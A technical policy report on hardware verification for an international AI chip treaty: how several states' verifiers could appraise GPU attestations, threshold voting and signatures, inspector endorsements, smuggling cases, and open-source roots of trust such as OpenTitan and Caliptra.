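Once five countries can read the same vendor's data, each can appraise the same GPU, and they need a rule for cases in which their verifiers disagree. Proposals for using several verifiers follow three arrangements, which guard against different failures:

| Arrangement | What each verifier appraises | What lets a bad GPU pass | What makes a good GPU fail |
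|---|---|---|---|
| Split by component | One part of the server | An error by the GPU's verifier | An error by the GPU's verifier, or by any other if the whole server must pass |
| Threshold appraisal | The same evidence | Errors by at least *k* of *n* verifiers | Errors by more than *n* − *k* verifiers |
| A veto for each state | The same evidence | Errors by every state's verifier | A refusal by any state |

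Under threshold appraisal, a result counts only if at least *k* of *n* verifiers agree. The strictest version sets *k* equal to *n*, which gives each state a veto.

### One verifier for each component

A server may contain an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs, and there may be no single verifier with the reference values for both. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to divide the work. In the hierarchical pattern, a lead verifier splits the evidence, sends each part to a specialist and combines the partial results. In the cascaded pattern, each verifier in a chain appraises the part it can, then forwards the evidence and the results so far to the next.

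Intel's Trust Authority works much like a lead verifier when it appraises the processor and sends the GPU's evidence to NRAS. Dividing the work this way lets a supplier keep its reference values private, but only one verifier checks each component. If each verifier wrongly accepts a bad component 5% of the time, altered GPU firmware has a 5% chance of passing, however many verifiers check the rest of the server. Wrongful rejections add up across components. If each of four components is wrongly rejected 5% of the time, about 19% of sound servers would fail.

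Deshpande and colleagues warn that a compromised lead verifier could approve a bad machine, and that any compromised verifier in a chain could block, delay or falsify the process. They recommend that each verifier sign its own results so that others can detect changes. A signature doesn't prevent delay, however. The IETF's remote attestation working group adopted their draft in May 2026. The draft is informational and doesn't specify how to choose the verifiers.

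### Several verifiers for the same evidence

*Handling Multiple Verifiers in the RATS Architecture* (Zhang, Labiod and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft, addresses the risk that a single verifier fails or comes under an attacker's control. It proposes that the relying party generate one nonce, collect one signed report and forward it to every verifier. The relying party then combines the results using its own method. The draft suggests a majority vote as one option when all the verifiers follow the same standard.

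In the passport pattern, the operator passes the verifier's result to the regulator, so an operator whose GPU passed one verifier and failed another could present only the pass. The background-check pattern prevents this because the regulator gets results directly from the verifier, but if the regulator switched between verifiers, its result could still depend on which one it asked. A treaty body should therefore collect every verifier's result for each attestation.

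Zhang and colleagues also propose a "Verifier Manager", which would recommend verifiers and lower the reputation of those that return minority results. This might suit a network of routers, where a verifier that disagrees with the rest is probably faulty. In a treaty, a verifier might be the only one to reject a GPU because only its owner had learned of a stolen key, and penalizing it would encourage the others to follow the majority. The draft expired in April 2025 with its security section still blank.

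### What five verifiers gain

Suppose each of five verifiers has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a GPU that breaks the rules, and their errors are independent. These rates are only for illustration. If *p* is the error rate, the chance that at least *k* of *n* verifiers accept the GPU is:

*P(k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ*, summed from *i = k* to *n*

Here *C(n, i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* verifiers from *n*. For a three-of-five rule, this gives:

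10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

That makes wrongful acceptance about 43 times less likely than with one verifier. But if the GPU is NVIDIA's, all five verifiers rely on NVIDIA's certificates. Let *q* = 0.02, another illustrative figure, be the chance that someone has compromised those certificates and can make the GPU pass everywhere. The total chance of wrongful acceptance is then *q + (1 − q)P(k)*, or about 0.021 for the three-of-five rule and 0.069 for one verifier, so the panel is now only about three times better. More verifiers can't bring the total below 0.02, because they all share an endorser. Lowering that minimum would take a second endorser or evidence that doesn't depend on NVIDIA's certificates.

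A compliant GPU fails if fewer than *k* verifiers accept it. If each verifier also wrongly rejects 5% of compliant GPUs, the choice of *k* has these effects:

| Votes needed to pass | Bad GPU passes, if the certificates are sound | Bad GPU passes, with the 2% certificate risk | Good GPU fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 24.2% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 2.1% | 0.12% |
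| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 22.6% |

Raising the requirement from three votes to four barely reduces the total chance of wrongful acceptance, but it causes more wrongful rejections. In a country with 10,000 compliant GPUs, about 12 would fail under a three-vote rule, about 226 under a four-vote rule, and about 2,260 under a five-vote rule. If NVIDIA revoked a certificate by mistake, it would fail at all five verifiers, so no voting rule could prevent the wrongful rejection.

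It is optimistic to assume that the verifiers err independently, because five governments might all run NVIDIA's SDK or buy verifiers that pass GPU evidence to NRAS. If one-fifth of each verifier's wrongful acceptances came from a bug shared by all five, the three-of-five rule would wrongly accept about 1.1% of bad GPUs even with sound certificates, nine times the figure in the table. Separately written software would therefore help more than extra copies of the same verifier.

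### One joint signature or five results

A treaty body could collect five signed results and count them. Alternatively, the verifiers could produce one joint signature, which requires at least *k* of them to take part. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, RFC 9591, June 2024) specifies a method for this. It is an informational document from a research group rather than an IETF standard.

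FROST divides a private key, *s*, into shares. The shares are points on a secret polynomial *f* of degree *k* − 1, where *f(0) = s* and verifier *i* holds *f(i)*. For a three-of-five rule, the polynomial is at most a parabola. Any three points determine the curve and therefore *s*, but two points are compatible with every possible value of *s*, so two verifiers learn nothing about the key. Signing takes two rounds:

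1. Each participating verifier chooses two secret numbers for one-time use, *dᵢ* and *eᵢ*. It publishes a commitment to each, a value that fixes the number without revealing it.
2. A coordinator sends the participants the text of the result and all the commitments. Each verifier returns a signature share, *zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + hλᵢf(i)*.

Here *h* is a digest of the text, the group's public key and the combined commitments. The factor *ρᵢ* ties the share to this text and these signers, and the weights *λᵢ* are chosen so that *Σλᵢf(i) = s*. The coordinator adds the shares:

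*z = Σ(dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ) + hs*

The resulting signature has the same form as one made by a single person who holds *s*, so anyone can check it with the group's single public key. The verifiers never assemble the private key, and a thief would have to steal three shares to forge a result. If one party generates the key and hands out the shares, though, it could keep a copy and sign alone, so rival states would need to generate the key jointly. Connolly and colleagues mention this option but don't specify how to do it.

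A joint signature hides information that a treaty body would want. It proves that at least three of the five verifiers took part, but not which ones. The coordinator chooses the participants, so a biased coordinator could ask only the three it expected to agree, and nobody could tell from the signature that the other two had objections. If only two verifiers are willing to sign, there is no signature, and an outsider can't tell whether the other three rejected the GPU or were offline.

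Five separate results would show who rejected the GPU and could include the reasons. Each state could also apply its own threshold to the results. The treaty body would have the small burden of storing five public keys and making sure that nobody withheld a result.

Joint signatures are more useful when a machine has to act on the decision. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, discusses chips that run at full capacity only with a valid license, which several parties could issue together. They caution that if every party must sign, each has a veto. If licenses required five keys held in five places, destroying one key would stop all future licenses. The paper therefore recommends considering rules that don't require unanimity.

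### When the verifiers belong to rivals

Verifiers that answer to rival governments may give false results on purpose. Suppose a GPU passes when *k* of *n* verifiers approve it, and up to *f* of them are dishonest. The threshold *k* must be greater than *f*, so that the dishonest verifiers can't pass a bad GPU by themselves. It must also be no greater than *n − f*, so that the honest verifiers can pass a good GPU without them. Both conditions can hold only if *n* is at least 2*f* + 1, so a panel of five with a three-vote rule can withstand two dishonest verifiers.

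Even then, the error rate can be much higher than the table suggests. Under a treaty, the US and China might each appoint two verifiers, with a neutral secretariat running a fifth. Suppose an American data center has a GPU that breaks the rules, and the two American verifiers pass it regardless. If the other three are honest, an error by any one of them completes the majority. The chance of that is about 14%, compared with 5% for one honest verifier alone. If the Chinese verifiers instead always reject American GPUs, the secretariat's verifier decides every case and the chance returns to 5%, so the five verifiers together are only as accurate as one.

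Adding two more neutral verifiers and requiring four of the seven to accept would reduce the chance to 2.3% if the Chinese verifiers were honest, or 0.7% if they always rejected. The two governments could choose the neutral verifiers by striking unacceptable names from a shared list, as parties to an arbitration sometimes do. Drawing verifiers at random from the remaining names for each check would make it harder to know whom to bribe.

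When verifiers split along political lines, their disagreement is easier to investigate than most diplomatic disputes because anyone with the same inputs can repeat the calculation. Verifiers that use the same report, reference values, revocation data and policy should reach the same result. Each verifier could publish digests of its inputs, which the secretariat would compare after a split. A mismatch might mean that one verifier had an older revocation list. If the digests matched, the secretariat could rerun the appraisal to find out whose result was wrong.

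Repeating the calculation wouldn't settle every dispute. China might say, for example, that someone had copied an NVIDIA signing key but refuse to reveal how it knew. A vote can decide what the treaty body does next, even though losing it wouldn't make China trust NVIDIA's certificates. The voting threshold should therefore depend on the action being decided.

Existing arms-control treaties differ in how they authorize inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of another member's site, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, which is not in force, an inspection requires at least 30 votes in favor from a council of 51.

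Under a chip treaty, one failing result could trigger a request for a new report within a day, and two could trigger an inspection. An annual quota on inspections would stop the Chinese verifiers from sending inspectors to every American site. The treaty could require a majority vote of the neutral verifiers to declare a violation, and exclude both rivals' verifiers from the vote.

### What a neutral secretariat could do

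The secretariat could send out nonces, archive the evidence and enforce deadlines. It shouldn't choose the nonces alone, because an operator who knew one in advance could have a GPU sign it before moving the GPU elsewhere. Each verifier could contribute a random number, and the secretariat could use a digest of all the contributions as the nonce. As long as one verifier kept its number secret until the check, nobody could get the nonce signed in advance.

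*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, notes that an inspected state may more easily trust a third party not to steal information or sabotage equipment. But a third party may take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. The paper suggests compromises, such as a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether AI agreements need an international institution, but consider one most useful for complicated procedures among three or more states.

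A secretariat that breaks ties would become a target for pressure. It would be safer as an archive and timekeeper, with several neutral verifiers outside its control.

### Evidence that crosses borders

Sharing evidence among states could reveal how many GPUs a country has and which firmware they run. An operator can't simply remove a GPU's identity from the evidence, because the verifier needs the chip's certificate. Chinese companies might also need official approval to send such data to foreign authorities. A treaty could arrange that approval in advance.

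Governments might accept this much disclosure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats chip ownership as less sensitive information than chip use, and notes that the US and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Evidence about training runs would be much harder to share, since it could expose model weights and algorithms.

For such material, Harack and colleagues propose a data center in a neutral country that both sides inspect and monitor. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without both sides' consent. Each side might keep the right to wipe the memory, because a physical attack on the center could expose sensitive data. If automated tests couldn't resolve a dispute, a human assessor could examine the material there and report a single bit, such as "compliant" or "not compliant". Having several centers in different countries would prevent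 any one host from gaining leverage by threatening to shut its center down.

Both sides could start building such a center now, but it would have security problems with no publicly known robust solution. For identity and firmware checks, sending the GPUs' signed reports to all the verifiers would be simpler.

### Mutual verification of hardware and code

States that share verifiers also need to trust the machines and code that run them. Harack and colleagues think existing technology makes it possible for rivals to verify a shared system, but only after major work to build hardware and software that both can examine. Once both sides have checked the hardware, remote attestation can help them verify the software running on it. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival technical teams develop the system together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or publish the designs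 and pay outsiders to find flaws.

If neither side could trust a single device, each could supply its own. Harack and colleagues describe three independently designed systems, one from each side and one from a third party, that would record the same network traffic. Each system would produce a digest, and a mismatch would alert everyone. Verifiers could work the same way, with three separately built machines appraising every report.

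*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that rivals use identical, simple and open-source designs for shared monitoring devices. Each side could scan the devices, take a random sample apart and oversee their manufacture. If one side doesn't trust the chip designer, as China wouldn't trust NVIDIA, the paper suggests that the two sides might create reference values together by simulating a compliant startup sequence inside protected hardware and recording the measurements.

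China would then no longer have to accept NVIDIA's reference values. But the two sides would still have to review the firmware's code for hidden functions and trust the protected hardware used for the simulation. NVIDIA would still be the endorser, so the 2% floor in the earlier calculation would remain.

### How a violator could use delay

Shared appraisal also gives a violator ways to delay a decision. Under a veto rule, a state can block a decision by failing to respond. FROST has a similar weakness, because a participant chosen to sign can block the signature by refusing to take part or by sending a malformed share. The coordinator can identify who sent a malformed share, but FROST has no built-in way to detect a refusal. Connolly and colleagues suggest excluding misbehaving participants from future signatures. A company with five servers can do this easily, but excluding a major power's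 verifier could end a treaty.

Suppose an operator with 5,000 declared GPUs has altered their firmware to hide work, and its government draws out the dispute for 60 days. If each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the cluster could complete about 10²⁵ operations in that time, enough for a training run at the threshold where the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers.

For ambiguous findings, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists increasingly severe responses: requests for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a pause of some or all of the computing clusters, and partial penalties. A government that wanted to delay could argue over each step. The treaty should therefore set a deadline for each step and make the next one automatic unless a large majority votes against it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for inspections.

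The system also needs a rule for verifiers that miss their deadlines. If a missed deadline counted as a rejection, China could make American GPUs fail by switching off its verifiers. If it counted as acceptance, an attacker could help a bad GPU pass by knocking honest verifiers offline. The secretariat could instead send the saved evidence to a reserve verifier after 24 hours, while still collecting new reports from the GPUs every day.

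A pause would remove most of the benefit of delay, but a government could make a baseless accusation to stop a rival's work. At $2 per GPU-hour, pausing 5,000 GPUs for 60 days would cost $14.4 million. The treaty could make the accuser pay that amount if inspectors found nothing, though a government might consider that a cheap way to slow a rival by two months. Limiting each pause to a few days would reduce the temptation, if inspectors could reach the site in that time.

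## Endorsements by integrators, importers and inspectors

Every state that appraises a GPU's evidence starts from the chipmaker's certificate, but the chipmaker knows little about the GPU after it leaves the factory. The server maker (or integrator) that installs the GPU, the importer that brings it into a country, and the inspector who sees it in a rack learn about it later. Each can sign a statement about what it knows, which makes it an endorser too, as RFC 9334 uses the term.

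| Endorser | Statement | Evidence behind it | Motive to lie | How a lie could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | These eight GPUs left our factory in this server, which we sold to this company | Assembly scans, test logs, invoices | To keep a buyer who diverts servers, or to hide substituted parts | The GPUs turn up in another server, or the chipmaker's sales records disagree |
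| Importer | These servers entered the country on this date and went to this operator | Customs declarations, shipping papers, delivery receipts | Smugglers pay more than licensed buyers | The operator never received them, or a stock count falls short |
| Inspector | This GPU was in this rack on this day | The GPU's answer to a challenge, photographs, a seal | A bribe, or pressure from a government | A second team repeats the visit |

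A false statement is hard to maintain when other companies keep records of the same shipment. If an importer sells ten servers to a smuggler and claims to have delivered them to a local operator, the operator's records will contradict the claim unless the operator lies too.

Records like these have already exposed discrepancies. In November 2026, Bloomberg traced an NVIDIA rack in a Chinese data center to Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built it (Bonifacic, 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*). Gigabyte is investigating (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China*). Bloomberg also found that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported $787 million worth of NVIDIA chips after mid-2025, when NVIDIA says it cut the company off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025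 ban*). NVIDIA's statement and Bloomberg's finding may both be true, because Megaspeed could have bought machines containing the chips from server makers.

### Certificates for a server's parts

Server makers already have a format for their statement, the platform certificate. It is a signed list of the parts in a machine, and each entry can give a part's manufacturer, model and serial number. The list is tied to a root of trust inside the machine, which on a server is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own keys. The Trusted Computing Group updated the format in January 2026.

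Anyone may issue a platform certificate, though the server maker usually issues the first. Integrators and resellers record later changes in delta platform certificates. The Trusted Computing Group classes both types as endorsements and leaves the choice of trusted issuers to the appraisal policy. A regulator could therefore accept Gigabyte's statements about which parts it assembled but not about where the server went.

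Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) tested such certificates on laptops and servers from several makers for *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a NIST practice guide (SP 1800-34). The maker, a reseller or the customer first creates the signed list of parts. When the machine arrives, an administrator boots it over the network into a trusted operating system, and a program scans the parts and compares them with the list. The organization can repeat the scan while the machine is in use. A mismatch may mean tampering or an authorized upgrade, which the organization can record in a delta certificate.

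The guide describes a prototype, and one of its main tools, written by the NSA, is for testing only. An administrator who scans the company's own laptops wants accurate results, but an operator reporting to a regulator might want to falsify them. An operator who controls a server's software can make it report whatever serial numbers the platform certificate lists, so the certificate for an AI server should identify each GPU by its key as well as its serial number. The Open Compute Project has a design in which the server finds every device inside it, collects signed measurements from each and checks the certificates. If the operator forwarded those measurements, the regulator could compare the keys with those in the platform certificate.

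Dell sells component checks as Secured Component Verification, and HPE and Intel have similar tools. The servers in NIST's project were general-purpose models, but Dell also lists the feature for its PowerEdge XE9680, which holds eight accelerators, so at least one large AI server can come with a component certificate. It is less clear whether the certificate identifies each GPU, or how many other makers' AI servers have one. A regulator could settle both questions by asking for a sample certificate before approving a server model.

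### Identities issued after the sale

Under the IEEE 802.1AR standard, the manufacturer installs a device's initial identity, and the owner can add local identities later. *Network Device Attestation Workflow* (2019), an early IETF draft, describes the manufacturer's certificate as a statement about the device as it left the factory. It suggests platform certificates for devices that pass through resellers.

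Some owners of network switches already issue local identities. Ecosyste.ms' *TPM Enrollment and Attestation of Networking Devices for Device Owners* (2023) describes open-source software that checks the identity in a switch's TPM, then gives the switch a certificate from its owner. Intel's asset tag is a related feature for servers. The owner writes a certificate about the server, and the TPM holds a digest of the certificate among the server's measurements. The owner could use the tag to record which data center the server belongs in.

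A regulator could issue local identities in the same way, after an inspector has seen the machine.

### Why labels are not enough

US prosecutors allege that smugglers fooled inspections that relied on appearance. They say three defendants linked to Supermicro filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers after shipping the real ones to China. Fortune (2026) reported that surveillance cameras allegedly filmed one defendant and a helper using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that they were allegedly preparing for a Commerce Department check in December 2025.

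The dummies were also meant to deceive Supermicro's own compliance staff. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported that one defendant had co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board, and that another was a sales manager there. If the allegations are true, a server maker's compliance staff could sign a false statement in good faith because colleagues in sales had deceived them.

A replica with the right sticker can pass a visual check, but it has no key with which to sign a nonce.

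### An inspection, step by step

Suppose two inspectors arrive unannounced at a data center full of Calder GPUs and pick an eight-GPU server in rack 14 at random from the regulator's register.

1. **Look.** They photograph the rack, open the server and read the serial numbers on the GPU modules themselves rather than on the box.
2. **Isolate.** They unplug the network cables and start the server from their own drive. Otherwise the operator could forward the challenge to a GPU elsewhere.
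3. **Challenge.** They send each GPU a different nonce and save the signed reports and certificates.
4. **Load.** They run a demanding calculation whose answer they know and watch a power meter. A small hidden computer with eight stolen keys could sign the nonces, but it could not finish the calculation on time or draw several kilowatts.
5. **Match.** They compare the serial numbers that the GPUs report with those on the modules. To tie a key to a particular module, they can load one GPU at a time and see which heat sink warms up.
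6. **Seal.** They close the server, put a numbered seal across the lid and photograph it.
7. **Certify.** They sign a local certificate with the eight GPU keys, the key of the server's TPM, the serial numbers, the rack, the seal number, the date and an expiry date one year later.

The regulator keeps the certificate in its own register, so the GPUs don't need room to store it. The certificate should contain each GPU's permanent device key, because the attestation key may change at the next firmware update.

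Three months later, the regulator sends one of the GPUs a nonce over the internet. The regulator's verifier checks the signature, certificates and measurements in the GPU's reply, then uses the device key to look up the inspectors' certificate. The regulator then knows that the key has just signed a report showing approved firmware, and that the GPU was in rack 14 on the day of the visit.

The GPU may no longer be where the inspector saw it. The operator could have moved the whole server the next day without touching the seal, and the signature would look the same. Daily timing checks would catch a server moved to a distant country, but one moved across town would go undetected until the next inspection.

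### What an inspector cannot see

The inspectors, who saw the server, can vouch for its location and custody in place of Calder, which did not. They also don't need Calder's certificate to register the keys, because with the server isolated and doing real work, any signature must have come from something inside it. If Calder had certified a GPU that doesn't exist, the operator would have no GPU to show the inspectors. If a thief later stole one of Calder's signing keys, the regulator could still tell the GPUs its inspectors had seen from invented ones.

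The inspectors can't tell whether the operator extracted a copy of a key before they came, or whether Calder kept one at the factory. Either copy would produce the same signatures as the GPU. With a copy, the operator could ship all eight GPUs abroad after the visit and leave an ordinary computer in rack 14 to answer in their place. The answers would match the local certificate and arrive on time, so the inspection would make the fraud more convincing.

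The seal helps a little if extracting a key requires opening the server, because an intact seal suggests that nobody has done so since the visit. But it can't rule out an earlier extraction, and it doesn't protect against extraction by software alone, which is how researchers obtained the secret in AMD's Milan processors. The regulator has to rely on Calder's design, or on laboratories that have tried to break it, for assurance that a key can't leave the chip. Surprise visits limit the damage from an extracted key because the computer in rack 14 would fail the calculation in step 4.

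### Repairs and resale

Seals are awkward for machines that need frequent repair, because a technician has to break the seal to replace a GPU. If 5% of GPUs needed replacing each year, independently of one another, about 34% of eight-GPU servers (1 − 0.95⁸) would need at least one new GPU within the year. In a fleet of 10,000 GPUs, or 1,250 servers, technicians would have to break the seals on about 420 servers a year.

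The operator could report each repair within a day, with photographs of the old seal and of both GPUs' serial numbers, and the repair company could sign a delta platform certificate. The regulator would mark the new GPU "unverified" until an inspector's next visit but let it keep running, because a mistaken attestation failure is expensive. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can condemn hardware worth millions.

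The regulator also has to revoke the local certificate of the removed GPU. A GPU reported as faulty may still work, and without revocation it could keep attesting under its old registration from wherever the operator had sent it. Calder's certificate should remain valid, since Calder might repair the GPU and sell it to someone else. The regulator could require operators to return removed GPUs or hold them for inspection.

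When an operator sells a working server, its keys don't change, so signatures alone won't reveal the sale. Both parties should sign a transfer record, and the seller should remain responsible for the server until the buyer has signed. An inspector can then issue a new certificate at the buyer's site. If the seller names a foreign buyer, the regulator can ask that country's regulator to confirm that the server arrived.

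### Corrupt importers and corrupt inspectors

Comparing server counts can expose a dishonest importer. The number of servers that makers report shipping to a country should equal the number that operators have registered, plus any that are in storage, have left the country or have been scrapped. Suppose Calder's partners shipped 500 servers to one importer, and operators have registered 410. The importer says the other 90 are still in their boxes.

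If 30 of the 90 boxes are dummies, inspectors who open ten at random have about a 99% chance of finding at least one, provided they test the contents. Testing can be difficult in a warehouse because an eight-GPU server needs far more power at full load than an ordinary outlet supplies, and NVIDIA's largest racks need liquid cooling. Inspectors could power up a server briefly without a full workload, or take a few to a working data center. The regulator could also require importers to install or re-export servers within 60 days, so that they can't use the excuse that the servers are still in boxes for long.

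If the server maker and the importer are colluding, their papers will agree. Calder's sales records provide another check because they show how many GPUs the server maker bought. Customs data from the exporting country provides a further check that neither the server maker nor the importer controls.

Inspectors could also be bribed to certify a server that was never in the rack, perhaps using nonces and reports the operator supplied. The regulator could wait until the inspectors arrive before sending the nonces to their laptop, pair inspectors from different employers, assign them at random and have another team repeat some visits, as in the Gujarat experiment. Under a treaty, each pair could include one inspector from each side.

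### The cost of a large fleet

Suppose a country has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, and two inspectors need 45 minutes per server. Inspecting every server once would take one pair 9,375 hours, or about five pairs a year. At $100 an hour for each inspector, labor would cost about $1.9 million. Leaving the GPUs idle during inspection would add $150,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Excluding travel and training, the total is about $20 per GPU, less than 0.1% of a $30,000 purchase price.

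On later visits, inspectors can check a random sample of the servers. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 50 of the 12,500 are missing, they would need to check about 730. That would take one pair of inspectors less than a third of a year. The operator can't get the same server counted at two sites, because its GPUs would sign with the same keys both times.

Disruption may bother operators more than the fees. The Trusted Computing Group notes that the largest AI clusters have almost no slack, so stopping one server can idle many others. The operator could offer several maintenance periods each month, and the regulator could pick one without saying which.

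Platform certificates would also reduce the initial work if server makers listed every GPU's key in them. The regulator could then register the whole fleet remotely and send inspectors to only a sample of machines from the start, but it would have to trust the server makers about the machines nobody had visited.

### NVIDIA's own site visits

NVIDIA already visits customers after shipment to check that its products "remain where they are permitted to be". Its November 2026 announcement doesn't specify what NVIDIA's staff examine or whether they challenge the GPUs' keys. Because the staff know the hardware, they would probably recognize a crude dummy faster than a government inspector would.

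| | NVIDIA's visit | Regulator's inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Right to open a box | Depends on the customer's consent or contract | Can come from national law |
| Response to a refusal | NVIDIA can stop sales | Fines, seizure or loss of a license |
| Who receives the findings | NVIDIA | The regulator |
| Later use | Up to NVIDIA | A local certificate for remote checks |

Megaspeed illustrates the differences. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's general counsel put the company on a no-ship list after it kept NVIDIA's staff away from some boxes. NVIDIA could do little else, and the later imports suggest that the list didn't keep its chips from reaching Megaspeed. Huang testified that he had learned the reason for the decision only that week. *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections,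 Huang says* (The News International, 2026) reports that he also couldn't confirm whether NVIDIA had told the Commerce Department of its concerns. If Megaspeed had refused a regulator's own inspectors, the regulator would have known the same day.

Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Megaspeed chose the firm and is paying it, the same arrangement that produced unreliable audits in Gujarat, though the census may still be thorough. Signed reports from every GPU, with nonces chosen by the regulator, would make the count much more credible.

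NVIDIA also has less reach further down the supply chain. Huang told senators that the end users of rented computing power are "not my customers" and that identifying them is a real problem, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). A national regulator can license a data center regardless of who sold it the servers, and can require it to keep records of its tenants.

More inspections would burden honest companies. Richard Rudometkin, whose firm sells GPU servers in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed screening now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". A Malaysian regulator could reduce this burden by sharing its local certificates with NVIDIA and BIS, if both agreed to accept them in place of their own visits. The regulator would have to persuade them that its inspectors had challenged the chips as well as reading the stickers on them.

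## Open-source roots of trust, ownership transfer and checks outside the chip

An inspector can certify a GPU's key without Calder's help, but Calder installed that key and might have kept a copy. Two open-source root-of-trust designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, let a chip's owner add a new key after delivery and control some of the firmware. Other proposals put devices around the accelerator, so a regulator depends less, or not at all, on what the accelerator signs.

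### What the two projects publish

OpenTitan is a complete security chip whose circuit code, firmware, documentation and tests are public. The nonprofit lowRISC maintains the design. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the chipmaker Nuvoton produces the first version and that Chromebooks containing it are on sale. Google expected to have the chip in its data centers later that year. The announcement doesn't mention any AI accelerators. OpenTitan's newest variant, described in lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026), is even further from AI servers because it is designed for wearables and connected devices.

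Caliptra is a block of circuits that a chipmaker builds into a larger chip, such as a processor or an accelerator. Microsoft, Google and AMD announced it in 2022, and NVIDIA joined later, according to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*. The project publishes a specification, the circuit code and the firmware. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that now helps run it, dates version 2.1 to September 2025. NCC Group (2023), an outside security firm, audited an early version and checked, among other things, that a chip in debugging mode could not produce certificates that trace back to the manufacturer.

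It is less clear which accelerators contain Caliptra. After talking to engineers, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require it in every compute chip they buy for their data centers, which would include accelerators. Briefly's *Microsoft shows off custom silicon keeping Azure on lockdown* reports that a security module with Caliptra 2.0 is standard in Microsoft's 2025 cloud servers, but does not specify which chips it is in. A regulator would have to ask the supplier which chips contain Caliptra, because a Caliptra block in a network card can't attest to the firmware in the GPU next to it.

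### How an OpenTitan chip changes owners

An OpenTitan chip divides control between its maker and its owner. The maker supplies the permanent startup code and signs the next stage, which it can update. That stage checks the owner's firmware against the owner's keys. The owner has four kinds of key:

- The owner key signs the chip's configuration, which lists the other keys.
- The unlock key authorizes a change of owner.
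- The activate key completes the change.
- Application keys sign firmware.

Suppose an operator has an OpenTitan chip in each server and must hand control of these chips to a regulator. OpenTitan's draft documentation describes a transfer to a named new owner, which would go like this:

1. **Unlock.** The operator signs a command with its unlock key. The command contains the chip's current nonce and the regulator's public key. After a restart, the chip accepts a new configuration only from the regulator.
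2. **Configure.** The regulator gets access to the chip, writes a configuration containing its own keys and signs it with its owner key. The chip restarts and checks the configuration.
3. **Install.** The regulator loads firmware signed with its application key. If the firmware doesn't start, the chip falls back on the operator's, and the regulator can try again.
4. **Activate.** The regulator signs a final command, with a new nonce, using its activate key. The chip restarts, replaces the operator's configuration and locks.

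The maker has no part in any of these steps. Under OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the maker can endorse a new owner for a chip that is already unlocked, but it can't unlock one. A home government could not take the chips back from the regulator by ordering the maker to use this procedure. It could order the maker to sign a deceptive version of the stage that carries out the transfer, but someone with access to the servers would have to install it.

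The transfer also gives the chip a new identity. The chip generates a random secret and derives a new attestation key from it. The maker's factory key endorses the new key, and OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* allows the owner's certification authority to endorse it too. While a chip is unlocked, its attestations show that it is unlocked instead of naming an owner, so the regulator would notice if someone had released a chip without permission.

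A thief with a stolen unlock key could transfer ownership of the chip. The regulator can prevent this by setting the chip to accept updates only from its current owner. The regulator could also keep the owner key offline and require several people to approve its use, as OpenTitan's documentation suggests. A treaty body could divide that approval among states. It could not use FROST for this, because OpenTitan checks a different type of signature, but similar methods exist for the type OpenTitan checks.

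A chip "based on OpenTitan" doesn't necessarily provide any of this, because a maker can sell a version with one fixed owner and no transfer. Even with transfer enabled, an OpenTitan chip on a server's circuit board controls only what the designer has connected to it. The regulator would own a trustworthy source of evidence inside the server, but the GPU would still sign its reports with a key that NVIDIA certified.

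### Caliptra's two signatures and two identities

If Calder built Caliptra into its GPUs, the regulator could hold a key inside each one. Each chip has fuses, tiny links that can be set only once, which store a digest of the manufacturer's public keys. Caliptra runs only firmware signed with a matching key. The owner can also register its own key, and the firmware then needs both signatures.

The regulator could therefore veto a Caliptra release but not write its own. In OpenTitan, the owner's firmware needs only the owner's signature, which Google presents as an advantage because owners control their own update schedule. The Caliptra veto is still useful, because the regulator could review and sign one release, then refuse every later one until a laboratory had checked the changes. But if Calder's home government forbade Calder to sign a security fix, the regulator could not supply one itself.

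Caliptra can also recover from the theft of a manufacturer's signing key. CHIPS Alliance's fuse list includes separate switches for revoking manufacturer keys, four for one signature method and 32 for another. Calder could disable a stolen key in each chip and sign with the next key.

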